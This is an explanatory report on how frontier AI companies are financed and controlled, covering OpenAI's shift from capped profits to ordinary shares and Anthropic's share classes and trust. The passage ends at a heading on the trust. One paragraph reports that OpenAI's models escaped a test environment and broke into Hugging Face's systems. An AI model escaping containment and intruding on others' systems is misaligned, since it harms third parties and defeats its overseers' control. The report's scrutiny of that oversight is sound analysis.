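# Who funds frontier AI companies, and how their funding shapes the pressure to sell products

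## How AI companies raise money, and what investors get

Frontier AI companies train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX run competing laboratories. All of them need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and those without a rich parent company have had to raise much of the money from outside. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment from three firms in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026): $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chip maker Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. Nine months later, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. CBS News reported that this was the largest sale of its kind in history in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*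 (2026).

Amazon and Nvidia are strategic investors in OpenAI, meaning that they also have a business interest in it, since both sell it computing. Like any investor, they receive economic rights and voting rights for their money. Economic rights are a claim on the company's value, through dividends, sale proceeds or a rising share price. Voting rights are the power to elect directors and approve major decisions. Most frontier AI companies have separated the two, so the people who stand to profit often don't control the company's decisions.

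### Shares, notes and vetoes

A company's capital structure is the mix of shares, notes, debt and other claims it uses to finance itself. The simplest claim is a common share, which gives its holder a proportional part of whatever is left after prior claims are paid, and usually one vote. Founders and employees mostly hold common shares. Venture investors, who buy into young companies hoping for a steep rise in value, usually get preferred shares, which carry extra rights. *Preferred Stock* (Rutan, 2026) divides these into economic rights, such as protection if the company later sells shares at a lower price, and control rights, such as board seats. The rights it lists are standard terms for start-ups, but a company with eager investors can refuse many of them.

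The most important economic right that preferred stock adds is the liquidation preference. When the company is sold or closes down, preferred shareholders can take out a fixed sum before common shareholders get anything. Gesmer's *What is it and how is it different from Common Stock?*, a law firm's guide, gives the usual order of payment as creditors, then preferred shareholders by seniority, then common shareholders. The fixed sum may equal the original investment or a multiple of it, and JD Supra's *The Power of Preferred Stock* lists 1.5 and 2 times as examples.

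A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on stated conditions, typically when the company next sells preferred shares at an agreed price. Until then, according to Holloway's *Preferred Stock*, the lender does not know what percentage of the company it has bought. Notes can also create accounting losses that involve no spending. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the gap arose because Anthropic's shares had risen in value, so the company had to revalue the notes that would turn into them and record the increase as a loss.

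Investors can influence a company's decisions through board seats and vetoes. The board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest transactions, and an investor may negotiate the right to name a member. An investor veto, which lawyers call a "protective provision", prevents the company from taking certain steps, such as selling itself, without the investor's consent. A contract can give a veto even to an investor with no votes, so an investor's share of the votes can understate its power to block decisions.

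### A worked example

Suppose a company has 80 shares, 60 with its founder and 20 with its employees, and an investor agrees that the company is worth 80. Each share is then worth 1. The investor pays in 20, and the company issues 20 new shares in return. The company now has everything it had before plus 20 in cash, so it is worth 100, and the investor owns 20 of its 100 shares. (Financiers call 80 the "pre-money" valuation and 100 the "post-money" one.)

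The founder's portion has fallen from 60 out of 80, or 75%, to 60 out of 100. That fall is dilution. It costs the founder no value, since 60 shares at a price of 1 are worth 60 before and after. It does cost votes, if every share carries one. To prevent that, the company can create a second share class, a group of shares with the same rights as each other but different rights from the rest. Here the investor's new shares carry no votes:

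| Holder | Shares before | Shares after | Economic rights after | Votes after, one per share | Votes after, if new shares carry none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 60 | 60 | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Employees | 20 | 20 | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| New investor | 0 | 20 | 20% | 20% | 0% |

The investor has bought a fifth of the company's value, and the votes stand exactly where they stood before the round.

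Extra votes for the founder have much the same effect. Founders and insiders at American technology firms with two share classes typically get 10 or even 20 votes a share, according to Fortune (2026). If each founder share carries ten votes and every other share carries one, a founder who owns a fraction *f* of the company has a majority as long as 10*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, or *f* is greater than one eleventh (about 9%). The founder in the example could issue one-vote shares until the company had almost 660 shares in total without losing control.

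Preferred shares would give the investor a liquidation preference equal to the investment and the option of swapping them for common shares. If a buyer paid 30 for the company, the investor would take 20 and leave 10 for the founder and employees, who own 80% of the shares. If a buyer paid 200, the investor would swap and take 20% of the price, or 40. Swapping yields more than the preference at any price above 100. With a preference of twice the investment, the investor would take the whole 30 in the first case and would swap only above 200.

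OpenAI valued itself at $730 billion before the $110 billion investment, which makes $840 billion after it. By the same arithmetic, the three firms would together own about 13% of the company if all the money arrived and bought new shares at that price.

### Private rounds and public listings

In a private round, a company agrees on a price with a limited group of investors and sells them shares that they cannot easily resell. Companies label successive rounds with letters. Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H in May 2026. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

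A public listing, or initial public offering, lets anyone with a brokerage account buy shares in the company. The company files a prospectus with the securities regulator, setting out its accounts and risks, and its shares then trade on an exchange. Preferred shares usually convert to common shares at that point, which ends their liquidation preferences. SpaceX raised $75 billion this way in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November at $83 a share, and OpenAI plans to list in 2027, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

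A stock market listing also changes how much outsiders can know about a company's finances. Anthropic is legally responsible for the figures in its prospectus, while outsiders rely on unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg for details of OpenAI's latest round. According to those people, whose account Deutscher relays, investors wired $11 billion on 6 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and up to $9 billion more could follow.

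### Why donations and venture funds no longer suffice

AI companies spend much of the money they raise on computing. To train a model, a company runs large amounts of text and other data through thousands of chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers slightly at each step. It pays for this, and for failed experiments, before it has anything to sell. Serving the model also costs money because each answer uses chip time. The company's bills therefore grow as people use the model more, whereas an ordinary software company can add a customer for almost nothing.

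Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A $1 billion donation would have covered about twenty days of that spending. A $5 billion venture fund that limited its risk by spreading its money evenly over thirty companies could invest about $170 million in each, enough for a little over three days. Venture firms such as Sequoia still take part, but four firms led the Series H together, and the three investors in OpenAI's February announcement were two giant suppliers and a conglomerate.

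Anthropic mostly did not use investors' money to cover losses. From its October 2026 prospectus, Mowshowitz counted $141 billion raised and $131 billion still in hand, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The capital backs promises of future spending. AI companies sign purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity over several years, often whether or not they use it. By November 2026, Anthropic's commitments and leases came to about $895 billion. Putting off long-term contracts is also expensive. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $17.0 billion. Rijo reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

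### Who pays for which company, and who controls it

Some laboratories can draw on a parent company's profits, which at Google and Meta come mainly from advertising. Even so, Google announced plans in mid-2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. xAI, Musk's AI company, merged into SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes through shares with ten votes each. OpenAI has been controlled since a restructuring by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, whose interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). At Anthropic, founders hold just over half of the general votes, but a trust elects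 most directors, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Company | Main source of money | Who controls it | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private rounds, with Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank the largest investors in February | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | December 2026 |
| Anthropic | Private rounds, then a public listing | Founders (50.1% of general votes) and a trust that elects most directors | November 2026 |
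| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Alphabet | Alphabet, whose founders hold shares with extra votes | 2026 |
| Meta | Its own advertising business | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | 2026 |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Public listing and SpaceX's other businesses | Elon Musk | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | Liang Wenfeng, founder of both | 2025 |
| Mistral | Private rounds, the latest led by ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines | Run by its founders | September 2025 |
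| Safe Superintelligence | Private rounds from venture investors | Run by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder | 2025 |

The last three rows contain older information than the rest. For Mistral and Safe Superintelligence, they show who runs the company but not who holds the votes.

### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of anyone the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's founding certificate. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good.

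The statute assigns no weights to the three. The test for whether a director has met the duty is very forgiving, since any informed and disinterested decision passes unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

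Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance, and in a private company the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% is worth about $25 billion, so almost no one except its largest backers could sue. At Anthropic's offer price, the $2 million threshold is about 24,100 shares. Members of the public harmed by an AI system have no claim under these provisions, because the stated benefit does not give directors a duty to them.

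On 29 July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery issued the first written ruling on how the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors apply when control of the company changes hands. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation short of cash, had accepted money from two existing lenders on terms that let them raise their holding from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price reasonably available. The court held that this duty does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation, and it dismissed the case (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*).

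*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, concludes that boards acting on an informed and disinterested basis should have "significant protection and flexibility". Their law firm advised Anthropic on its listing, but Greco and Guarnera, at another firm, read the ruling much the same way. The case was not a hard test, because the shareholders conceded that the directors were independent and challenged only the search for a better offer, not the balance among the three interests. The court left open whether it would look more closely at a board whose balancing was in dispute.

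So directors can turn down a higher price to protect the mission, but they will seldom face legal penalties for accepting it. Axios suggested that this legal status could lead some investors to value Anthropic's shares less. But MPower's directors had the same legal freedom and still gave up most of the company when it ran short of cash.

A company's legal form determines less than its contracts and bank balance do. Funding terms, including the supply contracts that come with strategic investors, create obligations that determine how much revenue a company needs and how soon. The need for revenue may then influence its research choices through commercialisation pressure, which is the push to choose work that brings in revenue soon over work whose return is distant, uncertain or not financial. Filings document much of how funding terms create revenue needs, but any effect of those needs on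 research choices is harder to observe.

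## How OpenAI moved from capped returns to ordinary shares

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a Delaware non-profit, so it had no shares to sell. Its mission was, and still is, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. Under its founding certificate, it could not work for "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former employee and several legal advocates, later took its name from that phrase and quoted it against the company in *An Open Letter*. Donors could get no money back, which limited how much OpenAI could raise.

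### How the profit cap worked

By 2019, OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. It set up a for-profit partnership controlled by the non-profit and described the terms in *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a limit. They also signed documents accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission.

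Before investing, each investor agreed with OpenAI on a cap for its returns, set as a multiple of its investment. Any returns above the cap went to the non-profit. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times their investment.

Under a 100-times cap, an early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The table shows how the money would be divided if the stake became worth $500 million or $5 billion and OpenAI paid out the stake's full value. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a hypothetical cap of 5 times.

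| Value of the stake | Investor, 100-times cap | Non-profit, 100-times cap | Investor, 5-times cap | Non-profit, 5-times cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | $0 | $50 million | $450 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $50 million | $4.95 billion |

If a $10 million investment has grown to $500 million, a 100-times cap makes no difference yet, because the investor has made only 50 times the original investment. That investor wants the company to grow as much as any ordinary shareholder would. A high cap therefore does little to reduce the pressure for revenue in a company's early years, and mainly determines who gets the money if the company becomes extraordinarily valuable.

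OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples. Microsoft, which invested in July 2019, was not part of the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* points out that OpenAI negotiated these caps investor by investor, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cap in "single digits" in 2021. In 2023, The Economist reported a rule change that would let the 100-times cap rise. OpenAI has not published the caps that applied at the end, so outsiders cannot work out how much it might have owed investors in total.

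Employees also had capped claims. They held profit participation units instead of shares, and the units entitled them to part of any future profits. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* describes a queue in which the earliest investors and employees were paid first, up to 100 times their original stake, followed by Microsoft and then the non-profit, which took whatever remained after the caps were reached. Sacra, a research firm, pieced this together from a few sources, so the exact order is uncertain. But an employee's payout clearly depended on large profits or on finding someone willing to buy the units.

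### The board dismisses Altman, and takes him back

The non-profit's board had full legal control of the partnership, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. On 17 November 2023, the board used that control to dismiss Altman. Some directors had questioned his leadership and his influence over company decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

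Altman returned within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Reuters reported at the time that investors were considering suing the board. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair.

Neither the staff nor the investors had the legal power to reverse the decision, but both had leverage over the board. The staff could leave, and because most of OpenAI's value lay in its people, a board that held out might have ended up controlling a nearly empty company. This threat was credible because Microsoft had the money and computing power to put the whole staff back to work. The threat of a lawsuit from investors was probably weaker, since they had agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns.

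The dispute shows that legal control is hard to use against a workforce that can leave together, particularly when the employees' own wealth depends on the company's growth. It does not establish that investors could direct OpenAI's research, because it was about one popular chief executive, and the directors gave their staff little explanation for removing him. The episode also set off OpenAI's effort to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

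### Why investors wanted ordinary shares

A cap of 100 times the money invested deters few investors, but a cap in single digits can make a risky investment not worth making. If a stake has a one in ten chance of growing thirtyfold and will otherwise be worth nothing, its expected return without a cap is 3 times the money invested (0.1 × 30). With a cap of 5 times, the expected return is 0.5 times (0.1 × 5), an average loss of half the stake. Venture investors rely on a few enormous successes to cover the losses from many failures, and a low cap limits how much they can earn from those successes.

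Investors could use their funding to press OpenAI to restructure. SoftBank made a $22.5 billion investment contingent on the restructuring, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). OpenAI's lawyers later argued in court that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026).

OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, would have ended both the caps and the non-profit's control. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the non-profit would have become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. Press reports put the non-profit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calculates that this would be between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

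The attorneys general of Delaware and California resisted OpenAI's restructuring plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of non-profits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She began a review in October 2024 and hired a financial adviser to examine the transaction. After pressure from Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps.

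### What each side received in October 2025

The recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. All holders exchanged their old claims for ordinary stock with no limit on its value. The Foundation received 26%, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. In 2023, the non-profit's direct stake was reportedly about 2%, although it also had the right to all profits above the caps.

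The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares later on set terms. If OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold when the warrant expires after 15 years, the Foundation gets additional shares, and the higher the price, the more it gets. A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 16.6% a year. OpenAI has called the extra equity "significant" but hasn't said how many shares it could be.

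A recent tax filing valued the Foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

New investors have since diluted these stakes. OpenAI's February round grew from $110 billion to $122 billion by the time it closed, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI has not published a full breakdown of its owners after the round, but the arithmetic is simple if all the money bought new shares and the Foundation and Microsoft bought none:

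| Holder | October 2025 | After the $122 billion round (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | about 22% |
| Microsoft | 27% | about 23% |
| Staff and other earlier holders | 47% | about 40% |
| Shares sold in the round | none | about 14% |

Amazon will pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. Until then, the Foundation's share would be about 23%. This is consistent with September's Not For Private Gain (2026), which estimated the Foundation's stake at "close to $200 billion". An unconfirmed spreadsheet that circulated in April gave the Foundation a higher share. According to Particle News, it showed Microsoft with 26.79%, the Foundation with 25.8% and SoftBank with 11.66%. The Microsoft and Foundation figures are so close to those of October 2025 that they probably leave out the new shares. At the $1.25 trillion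 valuation reported in November 2026, the Foundation's stake would be worth around $280 billion, not counting the warrant.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The Foundation controls the company through a special share class, Class N, which gives its board the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the right to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or to sell itself, according to the agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI. Further share sales can therefore shrink the Foundation's stake without weakening its control.

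Other shareholders have one way to push back, which is to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share voted and the Foundation used its original 26% stake to oppose a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. With a 22% stake, about 86% would. Investors are unlikely to manage that soon, but each new funding round makes it slightly easier.

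The most important condition is that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, rather than balancing it against shareholders' interests as they usually would. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but attends the company's board meetings only as an observer.

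OpenAI also agreed to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a cut in its own rights. The notice gives the attorneys general time to go to court, but they cannot veto the decision themselves. They can also act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties to the public. The public therefore has more protection than it does at other public benefit corporations, where only shareholders can sue.

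Outside safety and security, the ordinary balancing applies, so directors may give weight to shareholders' returns when they decide which products to build, what to charge or how much long-term research to fund. Commercialisation pressure would affect these decisions, so the strictest condition covers only part of the problem. OpenAI has also not said publicly what it counts as a safety and security issue, so it is unclear which decisions the condition covers.

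### How the Foundation has used its powers

The two boards have almost the same members. In October 2025, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory", arguing that the non-profit had never imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

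Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is some evidence against that. He testified that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had held up others. He said the company had not resisted. Nobody has disclosed which models these were or how long the delays lasted, so it is hard to tell whether the committee imposed a serious commercial cost or a few days' wait.

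In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain, which set out this sequence in its September review, could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. The case shows a practical limit on the committee's power, because its best-known right is to stop a release and the damage came from a model that OpenAI had not released.

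The review also found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. By September it had not done so. The two directors it added in July sat on both the Foundation's board and the company's, and each runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer.

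### What the public gave up

Critics of the recapitalisation mainly object that the non-profit lost its right to profits above the caps. In 2019, OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. Under that forecast, most of the money would eventually have belonged to the non-profit.

Whether the old arrangement would have paid the non-profit more than the new one depends on how much the company eventually pays out. Let *V* be that total, and let *C* be the most that all the capped investors and employees could ever collect. Under the old arrangement, the non-profit would have received *V* − *C* once the caps had been reached. Under the new one, it receives 0.26*V*, ignoring the warrant and any dilution. The old arrangement is therefore better for the non-profit when *V* is more than about 1.35 times *C*.

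The value of *C* is secret, so suppose it was $2 trillion. The Foundation would then break even under the new terms if OpenAI paid out about $2.7 trillion in total. If OpenAI pays out $1.25 trillion, the Foundation gets $325 billion under the new terms, compared with perhaps $25 billion from its old 2% stake. If OpenAI pays out $10 trillion, the Foundation gets $2.6 trillion, compared with $8 trillion under the old terms. The warrant would have to raise the Foundation's share from 26% to 80% to close that gap.

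So the Foundation gained in the more ordinary outcomes and lost in the extreme ones, which were the reason for having a cap. Not For Private Gain accepts that the deal might be fair if the warrant is generous enough, but considers this unlikely and raises a concern about the incentive the warrant creates. The Foundation earns more shares if the price rises tenfold, which gives it a reason to favour speed even though its committee is supposed to stop rushed releases.

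OpenAI replies, most fully in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), that the Foundation now has a direct route to large resources before AGI arrives. It no longer has to wait for profits that might never exceed the caps, and its stake grows with the business. The company also says it needed a conventional structure to raise capital. If that is right, the comparison above overstates the value of the old arrangement, because a capped OpenAI might never have grown large enough to pay out $10 trillion.

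The size of the 2026 round somewhat supports that argument. It is a weaker defence of the particular price, because OpenAI could have offered new investors ordinary shares and still given the Foundation a larger stake or published the warrant's terms. The benefit of having money early also depends on the Foundation spending it. The Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025 and announced in March 2026 that it would spend at least $1 billion, less than 1% of its assets, over the following year.

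### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, tried to undo the change in court. He sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a commitment to keep the laboratory a non-profit and enriched themselves by doing so. He asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion to a charitable trust. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations had come with no conditions.

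On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to reject Musk's claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jury found he had sued after the three-year time limit. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claim against Microsoft too. The jury never considered whether OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust, or whether they had broken it.

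Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

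## How Anthropic separates votes from ownership

At Anthropic, the two most powerful shares carry no claim on the company's value. One gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders as a whole. The other lets a trust choose most of the directors. Investors supplied nearly all of Anthropic's money, but those who can vote share the remaining 49.9% with the founders, who also hold ordinary shares. By contrast, the foundation that controls OpenAI also owns a large part of it, 26% when the company restructured in October 2025.

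The trust dates from 2023. In September 2026, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting majority, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

### The five share classes

Anthropic set out five classes of common stock in its October prospectus:

| Class | Who holds it | Economic rights | Votes |
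|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
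| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The public can buy only Class A shares. After the first day of the public offering, the banks running it used an option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed that it had raised $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and some existing holders received the rest. Seven suppliers and partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also paid $26.0 billion for 313 million Class N shares at the public offering price. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

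A partner with Class N shares gains as much from a rising share price as any other investor, but cannot vote those shares. If the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A shares, which the buyer can vote. This doesn't threaten the founders' control, because the single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the total vote, however many other shares exist. According to the prospectus, Class A buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" by voting.

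### How far votes and ownership diverge

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own 1.68 billion shares, worth about $139 billion at the offer price of $83.

The percentage of Anthropic this represents depends on which shares are counted. Outstanding shares are those that already exist. A fully diluted count adds the shares that would exist if everyone with an option or similar right used it, which makes each current holder's percentage smaller.

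The reported valuation of $1.5 trillion is fully diluted, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Dividing it by $83 gives about 18.1 billion shares, and the founders' 1.68 billion are 9.3% of those. The result is approximate because the valuation is a press calculation, not Anthropic's own figure, as Vonk points out in *Anthropic goes public* (2026).

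The founders must hold a higher percentage of outstanding shares than of the 18.1 billion fully diluted total. If 2 billion of those shares did not exist yet, for example, the founders would hold about 10.4%. Lichtenberg describes another holding of 846.8 million shares as about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares and would put the founders at 9.9%, though he does not say which share count he used. So the founders own around a tenth of Anthropic on any plausible count. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. His 240 million shares are 1.3% of the fully diluted total, so that earlier figure was probably rough or based on a smaller share count.

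The gap will widen if the founders keep their promises. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Class F would still give a founder a say over the controlling vote after giving away 98%, according to Lichtenberg. The table uses the fully diluted count and assumes that the total stays at 18.1 billion shares:

| Founders' position | Class A shares, all seven | Share of the company | General votes through Class F |
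|---|---|---|---|
| At the October filing | 1.68 billion | 9.3% | 50.1% |
| After giving away 80% | 336 million | 1.9% | 50.1% |
| After giving away 98% | 34 million | 0.2% | 50.1% |

Class F lets Anthropic's seven founders part with nearly all their wealth and keep control, and it lets the company sell new shares indefinitely without weakening that control. Ordinary extra-vote shares would not have allowed this. With ten votes a share, founders need a little over 9% of a company for a majority of the votes, so Anthropic's founders would barely have had a majority at the listing. After giving away 80% of their stock, they would have had about 16% of the votes.

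The founders can also vote their Class A shares, which raises their total from 50.1% to about 55% of the votes if they all vote the same way. Dario Amodei has further votes through two irrevocable proxies, which permanently authorise him to vote the shares of two charities. Rijo (2026) found these proxies in the documents attached to the prospectus and reported them in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

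### Who elects the board

The board has seven seats. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous reading of the company's charter, worked out who had elected each director as of 7 October, shortly before the filing. The last column gives the arrangement since the listing:

| Seats | Directors on 7 October 2026 | Elected before the listing by | Elected since the listing by |
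|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy | The trust | The trust |
| 2 | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders | General vote, with 50.1% held by Founder LLC |
| 1 | Yasmin Razavi | Preferred shareholders | General vote, with 50.1% held by Founder LLC |

The listing therefore took away the one board seat that investors had filled themselves, and Founder LLC can now decide who fills it. Under the old charter, the director whom preferred shareholders chose also had some influence over new share issues, because certain protections against dilution applied to any issue she did not approve.

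The trust has a board majority only when all four of its seats are filled. On 7 October it had three directors on the board and the shareholders had three. The charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. While the trust's fourth seat was vacant, Dario Amodei and the other two directors chosen by shareholders could therefore outvote the trust's three.

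Because the trust chooses most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from some of the usual requirements for independent directors. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance. In October, a separate safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both, so neither owes his seat to the founders' votes.

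### When the founders disagree or leave

The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share, so four founders can direct all of its votes even if the other three object. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

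Suppose that 70% of Class A votes favour a proposal and 30% oppose it. If four of the seven founders oppose it, the proposal gets 70% of Class A's 49.9%, or about 35% of all votes, and fails. If the founders deadlock, Class F's votes also split 70 to 30 and the proposal passes. While Class F exists, ordinary shareholders therefore decide a general vote only when the founders deadlock. A deadlock will become more likely if a founder leaves, because six people can split evenly without anyone abstaining.

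Class F ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then control the general votes, but they could not take over the board quickly. The directors would divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year. KSL notes that major American companies have largely abandoned this traditional defence against hostile takeovers. The trust would also continue to choose a majority of the directors, because Class T has no expiry date.

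The founders could keep control for decades, since any three of the seven can maintain it. The prospectus also covers the possibility that the trust loses its Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, even if the share's new holder had no commitment to them.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

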